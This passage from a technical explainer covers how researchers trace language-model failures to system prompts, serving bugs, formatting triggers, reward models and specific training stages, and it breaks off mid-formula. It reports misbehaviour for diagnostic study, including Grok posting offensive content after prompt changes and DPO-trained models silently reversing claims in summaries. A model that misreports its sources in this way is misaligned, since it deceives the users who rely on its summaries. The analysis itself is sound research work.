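To find out whether the failures were flukes, the researchers took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each rewording, for a total of 90,000 answers per search. Apart from the searches for unneeded mathematics, average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. Most failures that SURF finds are therefore repeatable enough to study, although a few of the 45 prompts could behave like Haiku's sums without changing the average much.

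### Instructions the user never sees

SURF normally sends its prompts without a system prompt. When Murray and colleagues repeated the work on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts, the failures became much rarer but did not disappear. The same parameters can therefore produce different failure rates in a company's app and when a programmer calls the model directly, so an investigator has to record the system prompt with every result.

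xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025 how far a few lines of instructions can change a model's behaviour. On May 14 it began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company traced this to a change in Grok's prompt on X. The change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, as xAI put it in a statement that IT-Online quotes, and the company promised to publish its system prompts from then on. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February.

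On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. According to xAI, an update the night before had brought obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations on the text of the instructions and found three lines responsible. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to match the tone of a post and to reply in an engaging, human way.

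xAI had also edited its published prompt a few days earlier, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. The lines that xAI blamed came in through a separate code change. Reading the published prompt is therefore a poor substitute for logging the exact text that reaches the model.

Czopek adds that Grok's training probably played a part. That is compatible with xAI's ablations, which show only that this model would not have misbehaved without those lines. A differently trained model might have stayed civil when given the same lines. Prompt and training can interact just as two training stages can, and giving the same instructions to an earlier checkpoint or another model would help separate their effects.

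Prompt changes can also do damage that nobody notices at first. In April 2026 Anthropic told the model behind Claude Code, its programming agent, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and found a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

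### Faults in the serving software

Serving software loads the parameters, processes users' requests and picks the tokens. It can fail even when the parameters haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such faults that overlapped for several weeks and made Claude seem intermittently worse.

From August 5, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long documents. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to Anthropic's traffic balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing. In late August, a configuration error also made some servers insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Around the same time, engineers rewrote the code that picks tokens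 and removed an old workaround, which exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable token. The bug came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

A hundred test requests have a 45% chance of missing a fault that affects 0.8% of traffic, even if they go through the same servers as everyone else's. Anthropic says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which also hid the damage. The clearest sign of a serving fault is a failure rate that depends on where the model runs. On Amazon's platform, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%. Training cannot explain a difference between platforms that serve the same model. Sending the same prompts through several platforms at different hours is one of the easiest ways to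 check for such a difference.

A similar comparison helped in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found shallower reasoning and a tendency to edit code before studying it, InfoQ (2026) reports. Direct access through the API had not deteriorated, which suggested that the models were not the cause. Anthropic found that, besides the length limit, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning in March and had also introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. According to InfoQ, the company's own staff missed the problems partly because they used different builds from the public.

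People who run open models on their own machines have even more software to check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, classified 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported by April 2025. They traced 45.7% to the software or hardware environment and 25.4% to the user's configuration. Most of the reports concerned crashes, so these shares are weak evidence about the causes of strange answers. But when a model produced wrong output instead of crashing, the failure often pointed to a defect in the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.

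### Different answers at temperature zero

Commercial services and common open-source software can give different answers to the same prompt even with the temperature set to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to server load.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests as a batch, and efficient code adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting tiny differences can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

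Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team replaced the relevant code with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds instead of 26.

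Deterministic serving is worth the overhead when comparing checkpoints, because any difference between their answers must then come from the parameters. Sampling is still needed, because a false answer that users see 40% of the time at a normal temperature may never appear at temperature zero.

Small differences can accumulate over an agent's many steps and change the result. *CoTrace* (2026), a study of agents that type commands into a terminal, always used temperature zero on its 102 test tasks. Repeated evaluations still varied by about two tasks in either direction. In the worst case, the same model solved 61 tasks in one evaluation and 66 in another with identical parameters and software. A gain of two tasks after a training stage would be weak evidence of improvement on such a test.

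### Broken plumbing in training and tests

The code that carries prompts, answers and scores to and from the model can also fail. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate rollouts and another to compute the updates, and because of numerical differences the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In a mathematics experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made the reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the team corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree exactly. Comparing checkpoints from the failed run would correctly point to reinforcement learning, but an investigator could then look for the fault in the data and the reward instead of in the mismatch between the programs.

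*CoTrace* describes a failure that looked like a lack of ability. The agent had to finish each task with a special submission command, but during reinforcement learning it never submitted anything in any run. Every rollout therefore scored zero, and without differences in score the model had nothing to learn from.

Raising the token limit cut the share of truncated answers from 88% to zero, but the model still submitted nothing, so truncation alone did not explain the failure. The team then checked the model's input. The software had discarded the formatted task instructions and sent raw text from the task catalogue instead. A separate setting had replaced the only remaining message that mentioned the submission command, so the model had no instructions for submitting. The working directory was also wrong. After the team rebuilt the prompts and corrected the directory, the agent began to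 earn rewards, and later rounds of reinforcement learning added seven solved tasks.

A score of exactly zero should always raise the suspicion of a cause outside training, but training can also produce a zero. In Ai2's midtraining experiment, for example, the GSM8K score of zero came from the training data. The quickest way to tell is usually to read a few complete transcripts, including every instruction as the model received it.

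Test software can also exaggerate a real effect of training. *CoTrace* compared its models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems, using a standard harness, the software that gives an agent its prompts and tools. The starting model solved 34.7% of the problems and the version after supervised fine-tuning solved 24.7%. However, the fine-tuned model submitted no solution to 155 of the problems, against 108 for the starting model. Among the problems for which each model did submit a solution, the fine-tuned model solved 51.0% and the starting model 54.2%. When each model ran in the harness that its own development had produced, the gap in overall scores shrank to 35.0% against 37.3%. Fine-tuning had mostly made the model worse at working in an unfamiliar harness, so an investigator should search for training examples that taught it habits specific to the familiar one.

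## Why a small change in the prompt can switch a failure on or off

Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects "Is 2+5=7?" every time but never rejects "2+5=7?". The other wordings that Murray and colleagues tried follow no obvious rule:

| Wording | Answers that say no |
|---|---|
| Is it valid that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it accurate that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |
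| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

A small change in wording can switch a failure on or off for several reasons. If the model was nearly undecided between failing and not failing, almost any change could alter the result, so the particular change is no clue to the training data. But if training examples tied the failure to some feature of the prompt, that feature is a good lead for finding those examples.

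### Close to a tipping point

A model computes a score for every possible next token. The difference between two tokens' scores is the log-odds of the first against the second, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)) if no other token is likely, where p is the first token's probability. If rewording the prompt raises the log-odds of a failure by 1, a failure with a probability of 38% rises to 62%, but one with a probability of 0.7% rises only to 1.8%. At temperature zero, the first change takes the failure from never happening to always happening, while the second has no effect.

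Each token depends on the ones before it, so one early difference can change the whole answer. For example, once Haiku has begun its reply to a correct sum with "No", it continues as if correcting a mistake. Longer answers have more chances to diverge. If a rewording has a 0.5% chance of changing each token, a 200-token answer has a 63% chance of changing somewhere.

A training stage can bring a failure close to its tipping point without teaching the model anything about wording. In the reward-tilting formula, a reward advantage of 0.45 with β = 0.1 adds 4.5 to the log-odds of a behaviour. A rewording that raised the failure rate from 0.7% to 1.8% before this stage then raises it from 38% to 62%. The rewording has the same effect in log-odds as before, so the larger change in percentages does not show that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to wording.

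A nearly undecided model isn't enough to explain Haiku's answers on the sums. No rejections in 20 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and 20 rejections in 20 with a rate as low as 86%. Unless the team sampled at a low temperature, the log-odds of rejection must differ by at least 3.6 between the two wordings, a large effect for one short word. Most of the failures that SURF found also survived rewording, so the model can't have been nearly undecided in those cases.

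### Hidden states that drift apart

Before a model predicts a token, it turns the prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer revises. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses these states to explain why prompts with the same meaning get different answers.

Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two such prompts at some layer, and Δh the difference between them. The gradient of log π(y) describes how quickly the log-probability of token y changes as each number in the hidden state changes. For small differences, the change in log-probability is roughly the gradient at h₀ multiplied by Δh, number by number, and summed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

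|Δ log π(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y)‖ × ‖Δh‖.

If either the distance between the two prompts' hidden states or the gradient were close to zero, the prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. In a ResNet that Liu and Chu trained to recognise objects, the hidden states for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. They found the opposite in language models. When they put science questions into 12 equivalent templates, the distance between hidden states in Llama 3.2 3B grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the bound on the difference in probability from rising.

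They then ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, or a factor of 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway through, and 0.73 three quarters of the way through. All 11 models they tested showed the same pattern.

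This shows that the difference passes through the hidden states, but that must be true for any two prompts. A model computes its prediction from the final hidden state, so replacing that state would remove the difference between any two prompts, even unrelated ones.

The bound is also a weak explanation, because a high limit on how much the output can change doesn't make it change. If Δh is at right angles to the gradient, the predicted change is zero even at a distance of 70. The approximation behind the bound holds only for small differences, and 70 may not be small. The distances also can't be compared directly with those for images. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, so their distances could never exceed 2, while hidden states in language models tend to get longer from layer to layer and can move apart for that reason alone. A fairer test of clustering would compare equivalent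 prompts with prompts that mean different things.

The measurements still help show which changes disturb a model most. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Typing errors probably have the largest effect because a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens. Within each model family, a higher average bound also went with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But no model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, and the analysis covers only a single next token.

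In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a more specific way for formatting to cause failures. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a task that required looking up an entry in its prompt, and the model's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the character that separated the examples. When a model processes a token, it gives different weights, called attention, to earlier tokens. With a line break instead of a space as the separator, the key that the model had to find received 25% more attention. The separator can therefore determine whether the model finds the relevant part of its prompt. But neither of these accounts explains why Haiku accepts the sum after "valid" and rejects it after "accurate".

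### Triggers learned from example answers

Fine-tuning data often come from many separate datasets, each with its own style of prompt and answer. A model that predicts the answers well will learn to use the prompt's style as a cue. If the cue has nothing to do with the task, it is a spurious trigger.

Murray and colleagues found a clear case in Tülu 3. The mathematics dataset numinamath makes up 6.8% of its fine-tuning examples. About 23% of the prompts in numinamath contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In numinamath, 65% of the answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it may make up the program's output.

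By Bayes' rule, the presence of LaTeX multiplies the odds that a mathematics prompt comes from numinamath by 23/0.07, or about 330. Suppose one mathematics prompt in ten came from that dataset and no other dataset used sympy. The best estimate of the probability of sympy use would then be about 5% for a prompt without LaTeX and 63% for a prompt with it. Relying on LaTeX as a cue would be sensible during training, and it does harm only when a user writes a formula in LaTeX.

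To test for the trigger, the team took questions from another mathematics dataset, MetaMathQA, and added LaTeX without changing their content, for example by putting dollar signs around the numbers. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. This increase is much smaller than the Bayesian sketch would give, presumably because the rest of the question still looked unlike numinamath. The effect persisted through both preference training and the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

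The team's other experiment tested reasoning. In some of Tülu 3's training tasks, the model extracts a fact from a passage and answers "YES" or "No". The prompts for these tasks have a recognisable layout, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and a section headed "Context:". Murray and colleagues used the same layout for 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%.

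To test whether the new layout made the questions harder to read, the researchers gave both versions to Qwen2-7B, a model with different training. Its answer length and accuracy barely changed, so the likely cause is Tülu 3's training. This comparison doesn't isolate the extraction tasks, because Qwen2 differs from Tülu 3 in many other ways, including its pretraining. Testing their effect would require retraining Tülu 3 without them.

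Larger models learn such triggers too. Tülu 3 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three models had clearly learned the three triggers that the team compared across sizes, though the triggers affected the smallest model most consistently.

Extra context can weaken a trigger. Tülu 3 sometimes denies true statements about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, when the question has a certain form. Putting earlier exchanges before the question made the denials rarer, even when those exchanges also contained denials. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model learned the trigger from short, isolated questions and does not detect it in a longer conversation. The failure may therefore disappear when an investigator pastes the question into a long test prompt.

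### Reward models that react to wording

Reward models are usually language models too, and their scores also depend on wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. It alters this set in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting quotation marks around everything or renaming the variables in a program. The ten leading reward models tested were less accurate on the altered versions, and did worse than chance under some of the harsher changes.

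In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, which shows that part of the apparent skill at mathematics was a preference for the boxed format.

A reward model whose bias varies with the prompt can make the trained model's behaviour vary with it too. Suppose a reward model scores flattering answers 0.2 higher on casual requests but no higher on formal ones. With β = 0.1, ideal training raises flattery from 5% to 28% on casual requests and leaves it at 5% on formal ones. The example answers would not contain this trigger. Wu and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning to look for such an effect, so it remains a prediction.

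They did test a remedy, which penalises a reward model for scoring an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ differently. If s is the score in the training data and α the weight of the penalty, the model minimises

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))².

On RewardBench's difficult conversations, the average loss of accuracy under the 28 changes fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that improvement came from a drop in accuracy on the unaltered conversations, from 70.6% to 66.4%. The rest came from a rise in accuracy on the altered ones, from 54.1% to 57.7%. The team also used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and to choose answers for further fine-tuning. With another language model as judge, the results won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with an ordinary reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same 28 changes to compare its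 own training method, Crome, with earlier ones.

### What each stage does to sensitivity

Measurements of supervised fine-tuning seem to contradict each other. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each run used one fixed instruction, either short or with a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested the models with ten other wordings. The table gives the standard deviation of the ranking score across those wordings, where a perfect ranking scores 100.

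| Qwen3 model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Fine-tuning made the two smaller models much less sensitive to wording. The 8B model was not very sensitive to begin with, and neither of its changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the difference between its two instructions is reliable and had the same direction in all three training runs. The difference for Gemma-2-9B was in the same direction but not reliable, and the difference for Mistral-7B was not in that direction. The developers had already post-trained all of these models, so the figures show the effect of an additional round of fine-tuning on a narrow task.

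In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) followed models through ordinary post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning made them sensitive to features of the passages in their prompts. They gave the models questions along with a passage, often one that contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, and recorded whether the answer followed the passage. For each feature of the passage they computed the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage the model followed has more of the feature than a randomly chosen passage it didn't follow, where 0.5 means no relationship. During fine-tuning, models became more likely to follow passages that were shorter, more fluent and closer to the question's wording, without becoming more accurate.

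These results are probably compatible. Fine-tuning on one narrow task trains a model to do that task however someone words the request. A model trained on a broad mixture of tasks has to infer from the prompt which one to do, and the prompt's surface features are often the easiest cue.

Preference training can reverse the new sensitivities or strengthen them. In Llama 3.2 1B, which Wangsajaya and colleagues trained on OLMo 2's data, DPO returned them to roughly their earlier level. In Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Tülu 3's data, it strengthened the preference for passages that resemble the question. The researchers attribute the difference to the preference pairs. In the 8B model's data, preferred answers scored higher on similarity to the question than rejected ones (0.192 against 0.161), while the gap in the smaller model's data was only 0.008. However, the two models also differ in size, and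 the pattern was less consistent on a fact-checking task.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks mostly kept the direction DPO had set. Murray and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they followed three of Tülu 3's triggers through the same stages. The triggers sometimes grew and sometimes shrank but did not disappear, and the team found no way to predict the changes.

Developers have also tried to reduce this sensitivity, usually by mixing several phrasings of each instruction into the training data. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), found that for 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. If three phrasings push a parameter by +3, +2 and −2, ordinary training averages them to +1. Sadrieh's gradient merging averages only the pushes in the dominant direction, which gives +2.5. In fully fine-tuned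 models, this nearly halved the variance between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Neither ordinary mixing nor adding a penalty for inconsistency reliably reduced that variance, though ordinary mixing did improve accuracy.

Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B Llama model on Tülu 3's examples with randomly varied separators, but it became no less sensitive to the character between examples in a prompt. They suspect this was because the training data contained no prompts with worked examples. Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator helped more, raising Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 29.9% to 57.8%.

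### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that models are less sensitive than such numbers suggest, because much of the variation comes from crude scoring. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the answers without letting the model write anything. If the model would begin with "The answer is B" under one template and "B" under another, this method may mark the same choice wrong under the first and right under the second.

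In one study, researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and used a language model, instead of the usual scoring, to judge whether each written answer was correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 28 percentage points to about 0.5. The rankings of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made almost no difference on mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring program already recognised equivalent answers.

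Some of the most dramatic figures may overstate how much a small prompt change usually matters. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators between the example questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 points for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46 points for GPT-4o. The gap between the extremes of 30 attempts is always much larger than the typical variation, and the standard deviation for GPT-4o was 8.8 points. On ARC-Challenge, the gaps for the four open models were only 2 to 10 points.

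The absolute scores are also suspicious. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% in Su and colleagues' tests and 83% in Hua and colleagues', while Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% and 90%. The prompts were different, but a gap this large suggests that the separator tests failed to count many correct answers. Some of a separator's apparent effect may therefore be on how the model formats its answer. Liu and Chu's measurements are open to a similar objection, because the probability of a particular next token can change without changing the model's final answer.

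In Choi's results, the scoring method mattered even when the model almost always gave a valid label. On a shopping-search task, Qwen3 8B produced one of the two permitted labels 99.8% of the time. When the model was scored on the labels it wrote, fine-tuning raised the standard deviation across instructions from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7, depending on the training instruction. When it was scored on which label had the higher probability, the standard deviation went from 1.4 points to 1.2 or 1.4. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are a reason not to draw conclusions about a training stage from one scoring method.

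Hua and colleagues' own data also contain some of the best evidence that sensitivity is real. They asked people to mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer switched between right and wrong when only the template changed. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, 48% switched. The researchers present the other 73% of all the questions, which were right under every template or wrong under every template, as a sign of stability. Average accuracy can stay the same despite the switches because they can cancel out. If a model gets questions 1 to 80 right out of 100 with one template and questions 21 to 100 with another, it scores 80% both times, but 40 questions have switched.

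GPQA's high figure fits the tipping-point account, since a model that is nearly guessing gives several answers similar probabilities. Some of the switching on other benchmarks may come from server noise, because half of the marked answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Still, Sadrieh reached a similar conclusion with different models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example, so a phrasing that helps with one question can hurt with another.

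Average accuracy is the wrong measure for tracing a failure, because the failure usually concerns particular prompts and a benchmark average can hide it completely. Several of the effects described above can also be observed without interpreting an answer. Anyone can see whether Haiku said yes or no, and a program can count the tokens in Tülu 3's answers or search them for sympy. A reward model's score needs no interpretation either, because training uses the score itself.

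### Using a pair of prompts as a test

The method used in the LaTeX experiment works for any suspected trigger. Murray and colleagues first guess that a feature of the prompt causes a behaviour. They then collect ordinary prompts from the same domain, add the feature to a copy of each, and compare how often the behaviour occurs in the two sets. Each prompt serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out.

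Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, use a similar design, varying only the instruction while holding the input, model, decoding method and output format fixed. They measure the share of examples whose label changes at all and, separately, how much more often the model gives the label that the new instruction emphasises. Separating these measures helps with diagnosis, because a model close to a tipping point will change its answer in both directions, while a trigger should push it consistently in one.

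A simple calculation separates the two cases. With one answer to each prompt, let b be the number of pairs that fail only when the feature is present, and c the number that fail only when it is absent. Pairs that behave the same way carry no information about direction. If the feature has no effect, b and c should be about equal, and

(b − c) / √(b + c)

will rarely be greater than 2 or less than −2. With 200 pairs, b = 30 and c = 10, the result is 3.2, which is strong evidence of a trigger. With b = 21 and c = 19 it is 0.3. Just as many pairs changed, but they show only that the model is unstable.

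The added feature should be the only difference between the prompts in a pair, which is hard to arrange. LaTeX also makes a question longer and changes how it is split into tokens, so a useful control is a second set of copies with as many meaningless characters as the LaTeX added. If those also raise the failure rate, LaTeX itself may not be the cause. Running the pairs on a model with different training, as Murray and colleagues did with Qwen2, helps detect changes that make the task harder for any model. Features are also worth testing in combination, since a failure may need more than one, like the OLMo 2 failure that needs a formatting instruction in the prompt.

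An investigator can test whether a training stage taught the trigger by running the same pairs on the checkpoints from before and after that stage. Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of answers before the stage, with or without LaTeX, and afterwards in 10% without LaTeX and 40% with it. The stage raised the log-odds of failure by 1.7 on plain prompts and by 3.5 on prompts with LaTeX, so it made the failure more common in general and also tied it to LaTeX. Suppose instead that the rates without and with LaTeX were 2% and 5% before the stage and 10% and 22% after it. The gap grew from 3 percentage points to 12, but in log-odds it stayed at about 0.9. The model had already learned the trigger from examples in the data of an earlier stage.

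## Finding the stage by comparing checkpoints and rerunning training

An investigator who has a reliable test for a failure can run the test on the checkpoint saved after each stage and see where the failure rate jumps. This takes little work if the checkpoints exist, but it only suggests which stage caused the failure. The jump may be noise, or the stage may have brought out a tendency the model already had. To find out, the investigator reruns training with the suspected stage skipped, changed or replaced with another model's, and repeats the test.

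### A failure measured after every stage

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, did both for models that misreport their sources. When a document makes a false or offensive claim, a model asked for a summary may quietly soften the claim or even state its opposite. The team wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in the central claim, which agrees with what the model has learned in one version and conflicts with it in the other. They measured

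gap = % faithful summaries (agreeing version) − % faithful summaries (conflicting version).

A model that is simply bad at summarising does badly on both versions, so its gap stays small.

In Tülu 3 8B, the gap was 6.3 points after SFT, 26.1 after DPO and 23.2 after reinforcement learning. In the 70B version it was 4.2, 31.2 and 31.4, and in Olmo 3 7B it rose from 5.0 to 11.3 at the DPO stage. The type of failure also changed. On safety-related topics, DPO raised the share of the 70B model's summaries that silently reversed the claim from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so a test that counted only hedging would have missed almost all of the jump.

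DPO multiplied the 70B model's gap by 7.4, but that ratio compares the total after two stages with the total after one. In a model the team trained itself on Tülu 3's data, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO, so DPO added 12.1 points, only about a quarter more than SFT had. Even this subtraction counts the whole interaction between the stages as part of DPO's effect.

Next, Zahraei and colleagues reran both stages without the safety examples. The gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety topics but got slightly worse on factual and mathematical claims, which nearly cancelled the gain. The safety data are therefore one cause of the failure on safety topics, and the rest of the failure needs another explanation.

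In a further experiment, they rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were the preferred answers, and reran only DPO. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, close to the 9.7 that SFT alone had produced. But the new pairs actively reward faithfulness, so they might have reduced the gap whatever its cause, and the result doesn't establish that the original pairs caused nearly everything DPO added. A fairer test of the original pairs would replace them with pairs that favour neither kind of summary.

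### What a jump can hide

The comparison with the base model is the hardest to get right, because a base model continues text instead of answering. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) tested models that skipped pretraining and learned only from post-training data. On mathematics and programming tests with a strict answer format, these models scored well above ordinary Qwen base models. Models trained in both stages did best, so pretraining had not reduced mathematical ability. The base models scored lower because they had not been trained in the required format.

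Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, which measured social bias in more than 780 checkpoints. Early checkpoints often failed to give valid answers on a multiple-choice test, even after five worked examples. The researchers instead used the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. Any checkpoint can assign these probabilities, even if it can't hold a conversation.

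Zahraei and colleagues avoided the problem another way. They took summaries written by the final Olmo 3 model and measured how strongly each earlier checkpoint preferred the faithful ones. On safety topics, the base model preferred the faithful summaries more often than the final model did, and the preference dipped at DPO.

Both methods measure the probabilities a model assigns to text, which can differ from what it does. A chatbot may learn to reject stereotypes in conversation while the probabilities it gives to sentences in plain text hardly change. In OLMo 2 1B, bias rose fastest in the first 7% or so of pretraining and stayed roughly level through all the later stages. This shows that the post-training used did not reduce the bias, but a stage designed to reduce it might succeed. Yahia and colleagues' conclusion that developers need to intervene during pretraining to remove the bias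 therefore doesn't follow.

The prompt format can change which stage looks responsible. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, so an unbiased model should give heads and tails equal probability. In plain text, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct showed little bias until DPO, when it began to give more probability to the result that led to the harmless task. Reinforcement learning did not change this bias in plain text, but increased it in the chat format. The base model has no chat format, so only the plain-text test covers every stage.

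Olmo 3 32B Think went through the same sequence of stages and showed almost no bias at any of them, so DPO alone doesn't explain the bias. Nguyen suspects the preference data, because the Instruct pairs compare chat answers, while the Think pairs mostly compare a strong model's reasoning with a weak one's. But the two models also differ in their example answers and reinforcement learning. Running DPO on the Think model with the Instruct pairs would test this directly.

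The stage with the largest effect can also depend on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracks how widely OLMo 2 models spread probability over possible continuations. SFT narrowed this spread more than DPO in the 7B model (42.3% versus 20.5%), but less than DPO in the 13B model (14.9% versus 25.6%). Sometimes no stage stands out. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the rate of confident false answers increased at every stage from the base model to Tülu 3 8B. It reached 3.83% after reinforcement learning, about 14 times the base model's rate but only 37% higher than the rate after DPO.

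Random variation limits how small an effect a rerun can reveal. Two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models because they start from different random parameters or train on the data in a different order. Yahia and colleagues compared ten such runs of Pythia 410M, a small open model. On one test, the overall bias score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points between runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.21, or 1.7 points, so a rerun would have to change the score by about 3.4 points, or two standard deviations, to stand out.

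By this rough standard, some of the data effects in the same study are doubtful. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the bias score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. These changes were measured with single runs of a larger model, whose scores may vary more or less between runs. Scores for narrow categories vary far more than the total score. Across the ten Pythia runs, scores for bias about physical appearance ranged over 19.44 points, compared with 3.94 for the whole test, probably in part because few of the sentences concern appearance.

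### Swapping fine-tuning data between models

A jump at fine-tuning can also depend on a tendency that didn't show in the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) developed a way to detect this, called cross-tuning, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination.

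Call the base models A and B and the datasets 1 and 2, and write f(A,1) for the score of model A fine-tuned on dataset 1. Averaged over the datasets, the effect of changing the base model is

½ [f(B,1) − f(A,1) + f(B,2) − f(A,2)],

and averaged over the base models, the effect of changing the data is

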